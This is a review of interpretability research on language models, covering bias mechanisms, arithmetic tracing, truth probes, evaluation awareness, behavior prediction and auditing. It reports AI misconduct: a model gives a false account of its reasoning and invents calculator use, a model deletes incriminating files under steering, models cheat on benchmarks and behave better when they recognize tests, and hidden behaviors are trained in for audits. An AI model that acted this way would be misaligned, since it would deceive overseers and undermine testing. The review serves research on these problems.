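A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts, such as "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die", lead to different choices. According to *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026), most studies of how context affects models look mainly at outputs, so it remains unclear how framing changes internal representations when the meaning stays the same. Activation patching would suit this problem because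 the two descriptions form a natural pair. But neither description is neutral, so a successful patch would show which activations carry the difference between them, not which description distorts the choice.

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in a list. In 2025, Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao studied what inside GPT-2 produces its preference for the first option. Position bias can also distort studies of other biases, so Owusu and colleagues averaged behavior over 20 random orders of the options, though they were limited to four orders when they ranked the paths.

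### When does finding the location explain the bias?

Vilas and colleagues pointed out that locating a component doesn't explain what it does. An explanation of a bias should also predict when the bias will grow, shrink or disappear. Owusu and colleagues can recover most of an anchoring effect from a small share of a model's paths, which is a strong causal result. But those paths could carry either a copied number or a revised estimate, and each would need a different remedy.

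Kim and colleagues come closest to an explanation, because they say what each stage does and test this by changing specific terms in the argument. However, they mostly explain how a small model gets syllogisms right, and they don't describe the computation that makes implausible conclusions harder. Bertolazzi and colleagues propose a cause of the bias that correctly predicts which models show more of it, but a shared tendency to approve would lead to similar predictions.

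Showing that a model shares a mechanism with people takes more evidence, because the human mechanism is in dispute. On one theory of anchoring, people start from the anchor and adjust too little. On another, selective accessibility, considering the anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it. Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy between the second theory and their early-layer results, but an early effect of the anchor's tokens doesn't show that such facts shaped the estimate. To test this, researchers could ask a model whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords, then check whether the question activates information about long, deeply indented coastlines and whether that information raises the estimate.

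Another proposed parallel is that reasoning reduces bias in both people and models. Psychologists often attribute belief bias and anchoring to a fast, intuitive process that slower deliberation can correct. Written reasoning reduced belief bias in the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. For anchoring, Huang and colleagues told models to set their own criteria before answering again. The share of questions showing anchoring fell from 35% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. Even a consistent benefit would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since extra reasoning could correct errors that arise in many ways.

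Kim and colleagues say that their circuit works differently from human expert reasoning, but experts who apply logical rules aren't the people whose belief bias needs explaining. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in the training text have true premises. If so, a model could acquire the bias from the statistics of human writing, without the competition between intuition and deliberation that may produce it in people.

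## When have internals contradicted a conclusion drawn from behavior?

In the studies of bias, internal evidence mostly left open the same explanations that the model's answers had. A contradiction would be a stronger result. It requires that behavior supported a stated conclusion and that internal evidence against that conclusion held up under its own controls. A mismatch between a probe's output and a model's answer isn't enough, because the probe may be wrong.

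### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got this answer, it writes that it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). A reader would likely conclude from this explanation that the model uses the method taught in school.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different computation. They used a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of sparse imitation network described earlier, to trace which features contributed to the answer. Two paths ran in parallel:

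- **A rough estimate.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- **An exact last digit.** A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, and the closest one to 92 is 95, so the estimate can be off by a few and still lead to the right answer. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so the model doesn't need to carry anything from the ones, as it would in the school method.

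Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model explained it, and found the same features. So the model hadn't switched to the school method for that conversation.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports a test of the path that computes the last digit of a sum. The model had to predict the year of a journal volume by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This shows that the model uses the path, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. A better test would be to insert a feature for "1 plus 1" while the model adds 36 and 59. If the model carries as taught in school, the answer should become 82, since 1 + 1 carries nothing. If it computes the last digit and the approximate sum in parallel, the answer should become 92.

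The model may have taken "how did you get that?" as a request for a method that a person could follow. Lindsey and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately. Either way, the model's explanation doesn't accurately describe its computation, although it is right that the model has memorized what 6 + 9 ends in.

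The finding still holds for this model and this kind of sum. But we can't use it to estimate how often such explanations are wrong, because the tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Working backward from a hint

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so 0.8 could pass for an honest approximation.

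The tracing showed that the model had worked backward from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for that 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features, the model's response moved away from 0.8. They then changed the suggested answer, and the model's written steps consistently ended at the new number. When the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 instead, it calculated correctly whatever the user suggested.

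This is a clearer contradiction than the addition case because the tracing, the interventions and the changed hints all agree. Changing the hints would have shown that the model relied on the user's answer, even without access to its activations. The tracing also showed how the model used the hint, but not why it used it at all, because the method doesn't trace why the model attends to one token rather than another.

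Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the tracing and think the model was guessing. The lack of any sign is weaker evidence than the interventions, because tracing could have missed a calculation.

### Wrong answers and truthful probes

When a model answers a question wrongly, a probe trained to recognize correct answers can sometimes read the right one from the model's activations. A wrong answer is therefore not enough to conclude that the model lacks the information. Some researchers have compared such cases to lying, as if the model knew that its answer was false.

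*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on questions with two possible answers. The last column uses a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
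| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True or false statements | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the model were lying, it should confidently give the wrong answer to many questions for which the probe is confident of the right one. Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of these cases only in the set of true-or-false statements, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two sets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Most disagreements occurred when the model, the probe, or both were uncertain.

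They attribute much of the probe's advantage to better calibration. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. Poor calibration can look like hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 90% for every true statement and 70% for every false one. Both are above 50%, so it always answers "true" and is right half the time on a balanced test. A probe trained on labeled examples could learn to put the cutoff at 80% and get every answer right. The model's probabilities already separate true statements from false ones, so the probe's success doesn't suggest that the model is hiding a belief.

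The comparison also favored the probes, because only they had been trained on labeled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers were 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 points more accurate on the true or false statements. The probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on the web searches. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and think a better one probably exists, especially for the true or false statements, where both models scored close to chance.

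Most of the evidence that these models were lying disappeared once the researchers examined how confident the probe and the model were. But calibration may not explain the whole gap in accuracy between the probes and the models' answers. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) tested older models on word meanings and found that calibration and fine-tuning improved their answers, but the probes were still more accurate.

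A wrong answer therefore isn't good evidence that a model lacks the information. But when a probe gets the question right, that is also weak evidence that the model believes something other than what it said. If Yu and colleagues' answer-basin hypothesis is right, the probe may measure little more than how much probability the model gives to its own answers.

### Passing a false-belief test

A typical false-belief test describes someone who puts an object in one place and doesn't see another person move it. The model is then asked where the first person will look, which depends on what that person believes rather than where the object is. A correct answer suggests that the model keeps track of the belief, but it could also come from familiar wording. Further behavioral testing was enough to undercut the conclusion for GPT-4, whose near-perfect score on one such test, mentioned earlier, fell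 to zero after a small change to the story.

Internal analysis can also support a conclusion drawn from behavior. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B answers questions about short stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing each other. The model labels each character, object and state by its order in the story. It stores the labels that belong together at the word for the state, such as "coffee". When a question asks what a character believes, the model uses the labels to look up the matching state. If the story says one character can see the other, the model also forms a label for this relationship and uses it to update what the observer believes.

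To test a mechanism like this, researchers can copy activations from a story in which a character sees the change into one in which the character doesn't. If the answer switches to what the character would have seen, the model uses information about who saw what. If the answer follows only the object's real state, the model passed the behavioral test for some other reason, and the internal evidence would contradict the conclusion drawn from it.

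Even a confirmed mechanism supports only a limited conclusion. Labels for order and visibility may be enough for short stories that say who can see whom, but they wouldn't be enough when the reader has to realize that a container is transparent.

### Good conduct in a recognized test

Safety researchers often test a model with honeypots, which are invented situations that give it a chance to misbehave. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, describes 100 of these. In one, the model can delete files that reveal its own misconduct before a compliance scan finds them. Sonnet 4.5 didn't misbehave in any of the 100, which suggests that it would behave well in real use.

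But in over 80% of them, it said the situation seemed to be a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it, and then nobody could tell from its answers.

To find out whether this recognition affects behavior, Anthropic selected 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrast prompts, such as a statement that the scenario is fictional and another that it is real. The researchers steered against each direction in turn while the model worked.

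| Test | Answers that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with the most effective direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so the increase there wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model. This control doesn't cover the four directions from contrast prompts, because the random features weren't matched to them in size. The 8–9% is also the highest result among 14 directions, at strengths Anthropic chose to make the effects as visible as possible. Most gave between 0% and 5%.

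Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots, so inhibiting the most effective direction removed most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the older model. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, so inhibition removed only a small part of the improvement. Either Sonnet 4.5 had become better behaved for other reasons, or the steering didn't fully remove its recognition of the test.

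In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic steered against a direction representing being tested, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

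Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In an earlier version of the model, the features' activations helped predict which answers would be misaligned, even among answers that didn't mention a test, but they explained only a small part of the variation. The model could produce these results without being deceptive, because recognizing a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

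### How recognition changes the behavioral conclusion

Let q be the share of test situations that a model recognizes as tests. The rate of misbehavior that researchers observe is then:

observed rate = q × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of the tests, researchers will see it misbehave in 1% of them. In similar situations in real use, which it rarely mistakes for tests, the rate would be close to 10%. If it recognizes every test, the observed rate is zero and gives no information about real use.

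Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might do something harmful because it expects no real consequences. When a model recognizes that a scenario is artificial without saying so, the behavioral finding is therefore conditional on what the model took its situation to be. This recognition doesn't show that a well-behaved model is secretly dangerous.

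Anthropic estimated how often Claude Mythos Preview recognizes that it is being tested. The researchers used a tool that describes activations in words and looked for descriptions such as "safety evaluation context". In automated safety audits, 7.6% of turns showed recognition of a test, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own everyday coding sessions, the rate of recognition was 0.3%.

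This comparison suggests that the tool doesn't find test awareness everywhere, but coding sessions are much less dramatic than audits. In one audit, a credit union customer hinted at suicide, and the tool described the conversation as a safety test. A real conversation like this might get the same description. Anthropic also built a probe from contrast prompts, but the probe's scores correlated only weakly with the tool's judgments. Such probes depend heavily on the wording of their prompts, so it is hard to know whether the probe or the tool was wrong.

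Inhibiting three related directions in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehavior, mainly cooperation with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 was more sensitive, and its deception rose more sharply than in earlier models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior have been modest so far.

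*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a different measure for the newest models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and doesn't require an effect on a choice.

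The main objection in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment that removes the awareness. The judge is itself a model, and evaluators that come mostly from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, a concern that *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises about an earlier assessment.

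Behavioral experiments can supply some of the missing estimates. In a small, tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the other honeypots, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. A researcher who used only honeypots would therefore have overestimated its honesty.

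### The most fragile conclusions

A model's account of how it reached an answer has been the least reliable basis for a conclusion. In both the addition and cosine cases, the model gave a plausible account that fit its answer, but it had done something else. A model's descriptions of its own dispositions may be similarly unreliable, since steering could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risk.

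Predicting good conduct in real use from good conduct in a test assumes that recognizing the test didn't affect the model's behavior. The evidence against this assumption is strong for some Claude models and scenarios and absent for others, so correcting all test results by a fixed amount wouldn't work.

Conclusions based on what is missing from a model's output are also weak. A model that answers wrongly may still have the information, one that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it, and Claude could cheat under "desperate" steering without sounding desperate.

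Claims that stay close to the observed behavior have held up much better. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59, and Sonnet 4.5 did leave the files alone.

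## Can internal measurements predict behavior that has not been tested?

Researchers need an internal measurement to learn what a model will do in situations they haven't tried. They watched Sonnet 4.5 leave the incriminating files alone, so they didn't need one to learn that.

Prediction is a stricter test than agreement after the fact. A researcher who already knows the result can usually find a layer, a direction or an explanation that fits it, which is why both the emotional and the situational accounts of Claude's cheating could absorb almost any finding. A prediction made in advance can be wrong. A sound design has four steps:

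1. Fix the measure, including the direction, the layer and the threshold.
2. Write down what behavior it predicts.
3. Test the prediction in situations that played no part in building the measure.
4. Compare it with the best cheap behavioral predictor, such as a few trial runs.

### Incremental validity

The fourth step tests incremental validity, which is how much a measure improves predictions that people could already make without it.

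Suppose a researcher wants to predict how often a model will abandon each of many types of coding task. A pretest with five trial runs per type correlates with the later rate at a = 0.75, and a probe that reads the task description correlates with it at b = 0.60. If the pretest and the probe correlate with each other at c, the best linear combination of the two explains this share of the variation:

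R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

| Correlation between pretest and probe (c) | Pretest alone | Probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 36% | 77% |

The probe is equally accurate in both rows. In the first row, it adds about one percentage point, because it mostly repeats what the pretest already showed.

### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, come close to this design. They wrote physics problems in four versions that differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra system to prove that the answer stayed the same. They called a model sensitive to a problem if changing the detail cut its probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more, a threshold they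 registered before training any probe. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to half of 140 problems.

A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, taken from the best of 28 layers, predicted which problems these were with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the prompt's words reached 0.651, but one that used the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727. Adding activations to a combination of measurements that take little compute raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain is −0.001 to 0.137, and the gain over the uncertainty classifier alone is smaller.

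Mishra and colleagues froze a probe and tested it on 15 problems they wrote afterward, and its AUROC was 0.820. Ten of these problems restated a quantity in different units, and the model had been sensitive to every earlier problem of that type. A probe that detected only the problem type could therefore have scored well. Within each type, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.69.

### Predicting correct answers from the question alone

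In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only its activations at the question's last token, before it had written anything. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the mean activations for trivia questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They then tested this direction on other kinds of question.

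It was compared with the model's own stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the same trivia results, whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text. The table shows the average AUROC over six models.

| Questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
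| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Math word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Predicting more trivia results doesn't require activations, because the text classifier did slightly better than the direction. The direction was more useful on new kinds of factual question and on simple arithmetic, although Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better on arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835). A researcher with some answers about cities could have trained the text classifier on those, so the direction's advantage is clearest for kinds of question that nobody has tried. On multi-step word problems, all three methods were close to guessing.

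The activations contain information about success at math, but a direction learned from trivia doesn't capture it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on math problems instead. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for a classifier based on word counts.

These forecasts got worse when a model reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high level, so some of the information was still present in a form that the linear probe missed. Some decline is unsurprising, because a model that reasons for longer can correct its early mistakes.

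A correctness probe may also measure how hard the question is for any model. To check this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. Overall, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so the researchers also looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. In those cases, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on math.

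*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that a probe was better at recognizing hard questions than at recognizing failing attempts. The probe, which used activations recorded before the answer, beat a word-count classifier by 0.131 AUROC across questions. Among different answers to the same question, its advantage was 0.044, with an interval that included zero.

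### Forecasting what training will do to a model

Persona vectors, the trait directions behind the activation scores described earlier, can also forecast how a model will change during training. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, Lambert describes how they can screen training data:

forecast shift = average projection of the training replies − average projection of the model's own replies

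Suppose the training replies have an average projection of 6 onto a sycophancy direction, and the model's own replies to the same prompts average 2. The difference of 4, which researchers can calculate before training, predicts that training on this data will make the model more sycophantic. A simpler method is to have another language model read the data and flag sycophantic replies. A forecast based on projections needs to add to what this method finds, and according to Lambert, the projections catch problems that such filters miss.

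Two later studies tested related forecasts, though neither repeated this one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Activations recorded before this training explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the trained model's answers were. The model's alignment scores from before training had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the later scores, so they explained about 9% of the variation. But fitting the activation-based predictor required the trained model's scores on other questions from the same set, so it could help a researcher who had already tested the trained model on some questions but couldn't provide a warning before training.

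Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a strong behavioral predictor. They trained five models to give unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice there and elsewhere. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. Fitting the line on four models and using it to predict the fifth gave a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 in a parallel experiment on sycophancy.

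This method needs no activations, but it needs a trained model to test and earlier models to fit the line. A persona vector can give a warning before training, but once the model exists, an internal measure would have to predict behavior better than a test in one domain already does.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the layers where steering worked best were a poor guide to how far a trained behavior would spread. Steering produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers. But when they trained only three layers at a time, the later the layers were, the less unsafe behavior spread to other domains.

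### Predicting where steering will succeed

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. Billa measured how often the correct next word already ranked first at that layer. This measurement requires no training or steering.

Across 24 matched pairs of answer categories, the highest score at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a chosen word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, steering worked well for continents but had almost no effect for concepts related to odd and even numbers.

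Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and, as expected, couldn't be steered. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in three others. It also depended on the matching, since it was 0.18 and not statistically significant across five families that differed in format and number of possible answers.

A trained probe could classify the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers did nothing, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering would work. Billa explains that steering works when the direction already points toward the target word in the model's output. That makes the prediction less surprising, since the logit lens and the steering test both measure the probability of a single word. The score also closely follows how often the model answers correctly,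 so it should be tested against ordinary accuracy, which is easier to measure. An anxiety vector is supposed to affect decisions over many sentences, and these results don't show whether the method would work for it. The emotion study's correlation between preference probes and steering effects is closer to that case.

### Predictions borrowed from human psychology

A prediction can also come from theory. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of neurons associated with the Big Five traits and tested the models on six benchmarks. They predicted from research on people that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion would improve performance and that high neuroticism would reduce it. They report that 14 of 19 comparisons went in the predicted direction.

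If each comparison were an independent coin flip, 14 or more would match about 3% of the time. But chance is a weak baseline here, because a rule that always picked the high setting would also match most of the predictions, without assuming any parallel to human psychology. Chen and colleagues predicted that the high setting would do better for three of the four traits. For agreeableness, they predicted only that the effect would depend on the task, but the high setting usually did better there too. Low settings may simply damage the models more.

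Neuroticism is the best test because the two accounts differ on it. The human prediction was right in 57.1% of comparisons, close to chance. The published figures are also inconsistent. The match rates for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism imply at least 18 matches among those three traits alone, and the openness result refers to eight benchmarks. Leaving agreeableness without a predicted direction also removed a trait that could have produced misses.

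### Do internal tools help find hidden behaviors?

An auditor has to work out what a model would do in situations that nobody has thought to test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools that examine a model's internals add to ordinary questioning. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior.

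The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools, which didn't use activations, had another model write many varied prompts and returned all the answers. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

Internal tools helped in some cases. Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Five internal tools raised success on those with the weaker training against confession from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On those with the stronger training, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering models toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

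Useful evidence often didn't lead to a correct guess, for three reasons:

- **The agent underused its tools.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never called it.
- **Some tools misled it.** Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.
- **It didn't see what the evidence meant.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

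In one successful case, autoencoder features about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. With each of two prompt-writing tools, it found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

These results measure a tool together with the agent using it, so they don't show that the activations lacked the information. A more capable agent might benefit more from the same tool. The hidden behaviors also came from narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than behaviors that develop in other ways.

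### How far the predictions reach

Most of these measures predict a single answer moments before the model gives it. The forecast from training data covers the longest span, a whole training run. A direction can remain usable for even longer. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors early in the training of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished assistant, but this doesn't predict how the assistant behaves without steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its findings about their traits apply to other models or still hold after further training.

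The furthest a correctness direction has generalized is from trivia to other short factual questions and simple sums. It failed on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. Long agent tasks, where a model might cheat or cover up what it did, differ even more from trivia. To test a "desperate" vector on such tasks, researchers could fix its threshold on one set of coding tasks and use it to predict cheating on a different kind of agent task. The vector would need to predict cheating better than a simple count of how many times the model's code has already failed its checks.

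## How should conflicting behavioral and internal evidence be weighed?

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task while its score along a "desperate" direction stays low. A researcher who trusts behavior more might conclude that the direction doesn't measure desperation, while one who trusts activations more might conclude that the cheating had nothing to do with desperation. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers would let one kind of evidence overrule the other, while others would give neither priority.

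### Behavior first

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticize a common way of attributing beliefs to models. Researchers list the features a belief should have, find an internal state with those features, and call it a belief. On one such list, the state must be usually accurate, fit with the model's other beliefs, occur across subjects, and guide what the model writes.

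Their main objection is that states other than beliefs can meet these conditions. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence, but Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to help.

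The labels a researcher chooses may influence the result. When researchers probed a model trained on the board game Othello, they got very different results depending on whether they labeled the squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a direction labeled "truth" might instead track what experts widely believe.

One proposal is to study behavior across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and amounts of earlier context. It draws on an example from neuroscience, where scientists had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover a wide area. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover a small area. When they applied these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*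 (2026) makes a related point about models, which is that behavioral tests can specify exactly what interpretability researchers should try to explain.

Friedman and Duede want these tests to be severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it, so a pass is evidence for the hypothesis. Friedman and Duede also want a failure to show that the model almost certainly lacks the ability, at least in that context. This is a different requirement, because a very hard exam can meet the first while many capable students still fail it.

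Friedman and Duede's argument shows that a probe score from a single context can't establish a belief, but not that behavioral evidence should outweigh internal evidence when the two conflict. A researcher could vary the stakes and record the probe score each time, which would make the probe part of the severe test. Behavioral tests also become less severe when a model recognizes them, since a deceptive model could then pass a test of honesty. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect that they are being observed, and that interpretability may produce important results.

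### Mechanisms first

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that behavior isn't enough because very different processes can produce the same behavior. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to people's unintended cues. When a child passes a psychological test, we have good reason to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's. We have no such reason for a language model trained on much of the internet, so passing the test is weaker evidence that the model has the ability. Grzankowski thinks researchers should look inside the model instead.

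The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks evidence similarly. It distinguishes evidence about behavior, about the information that activations encode, and about whether the model causally uses that information. It treats the last as the strongest evidence for claims about cognition, but says such evidence is scarce, and mostly absent for models that work as agents.

Clever Hans supports this position less than it seems to. Investigators exposed the cueing without examining the horse's brain, by putting blinders on him and having people who didn't know the answers ask the questions. Either arithmetic or cueing could explain his usual performances, but these well-chosen tests distinguished between them. How much behavior reveals also depends on the task. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), models' forced choices between words revealed more about the similarities in their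 activations than free word association did.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a more moderate version. The philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone, while David Lewis allowed the use of all the physical facts. Chalmers adapts Lewis's approach to AI, so the evidence includes a model's behavior (its inputs and outputs) as well as its weights and activations.

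Chalmers also explains why activations are hard to interpret. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model could also represent the same outcome as a fact or as a goal. Probes can sometimes read belief-like states, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals. Many philosophical theories hold that what a state represents also depends on the system's environment, so even a complete record of the activations might not show what the model represents.

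### Comparing theories on all the evidence

A third approach is to ask which theory best explains the behavioral and internal results together. The persona selection model, on which later training refines one of many characters that a model has learned to simulate, is a good example. Marks and colleagues support it with three kinds of evidence:

- **Behavior.** Claude explains people's craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it named making paperclips, a stock goal of AIs in stories.
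- **Generalization.** Training models to write insecure code can make them say they want to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this doesn't happen, presumably because the code no longer suggests a malicious author.
- **Internals.** A feature that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In other models, a direction associated with the Assistant exists even before the training that turns them into assistants.

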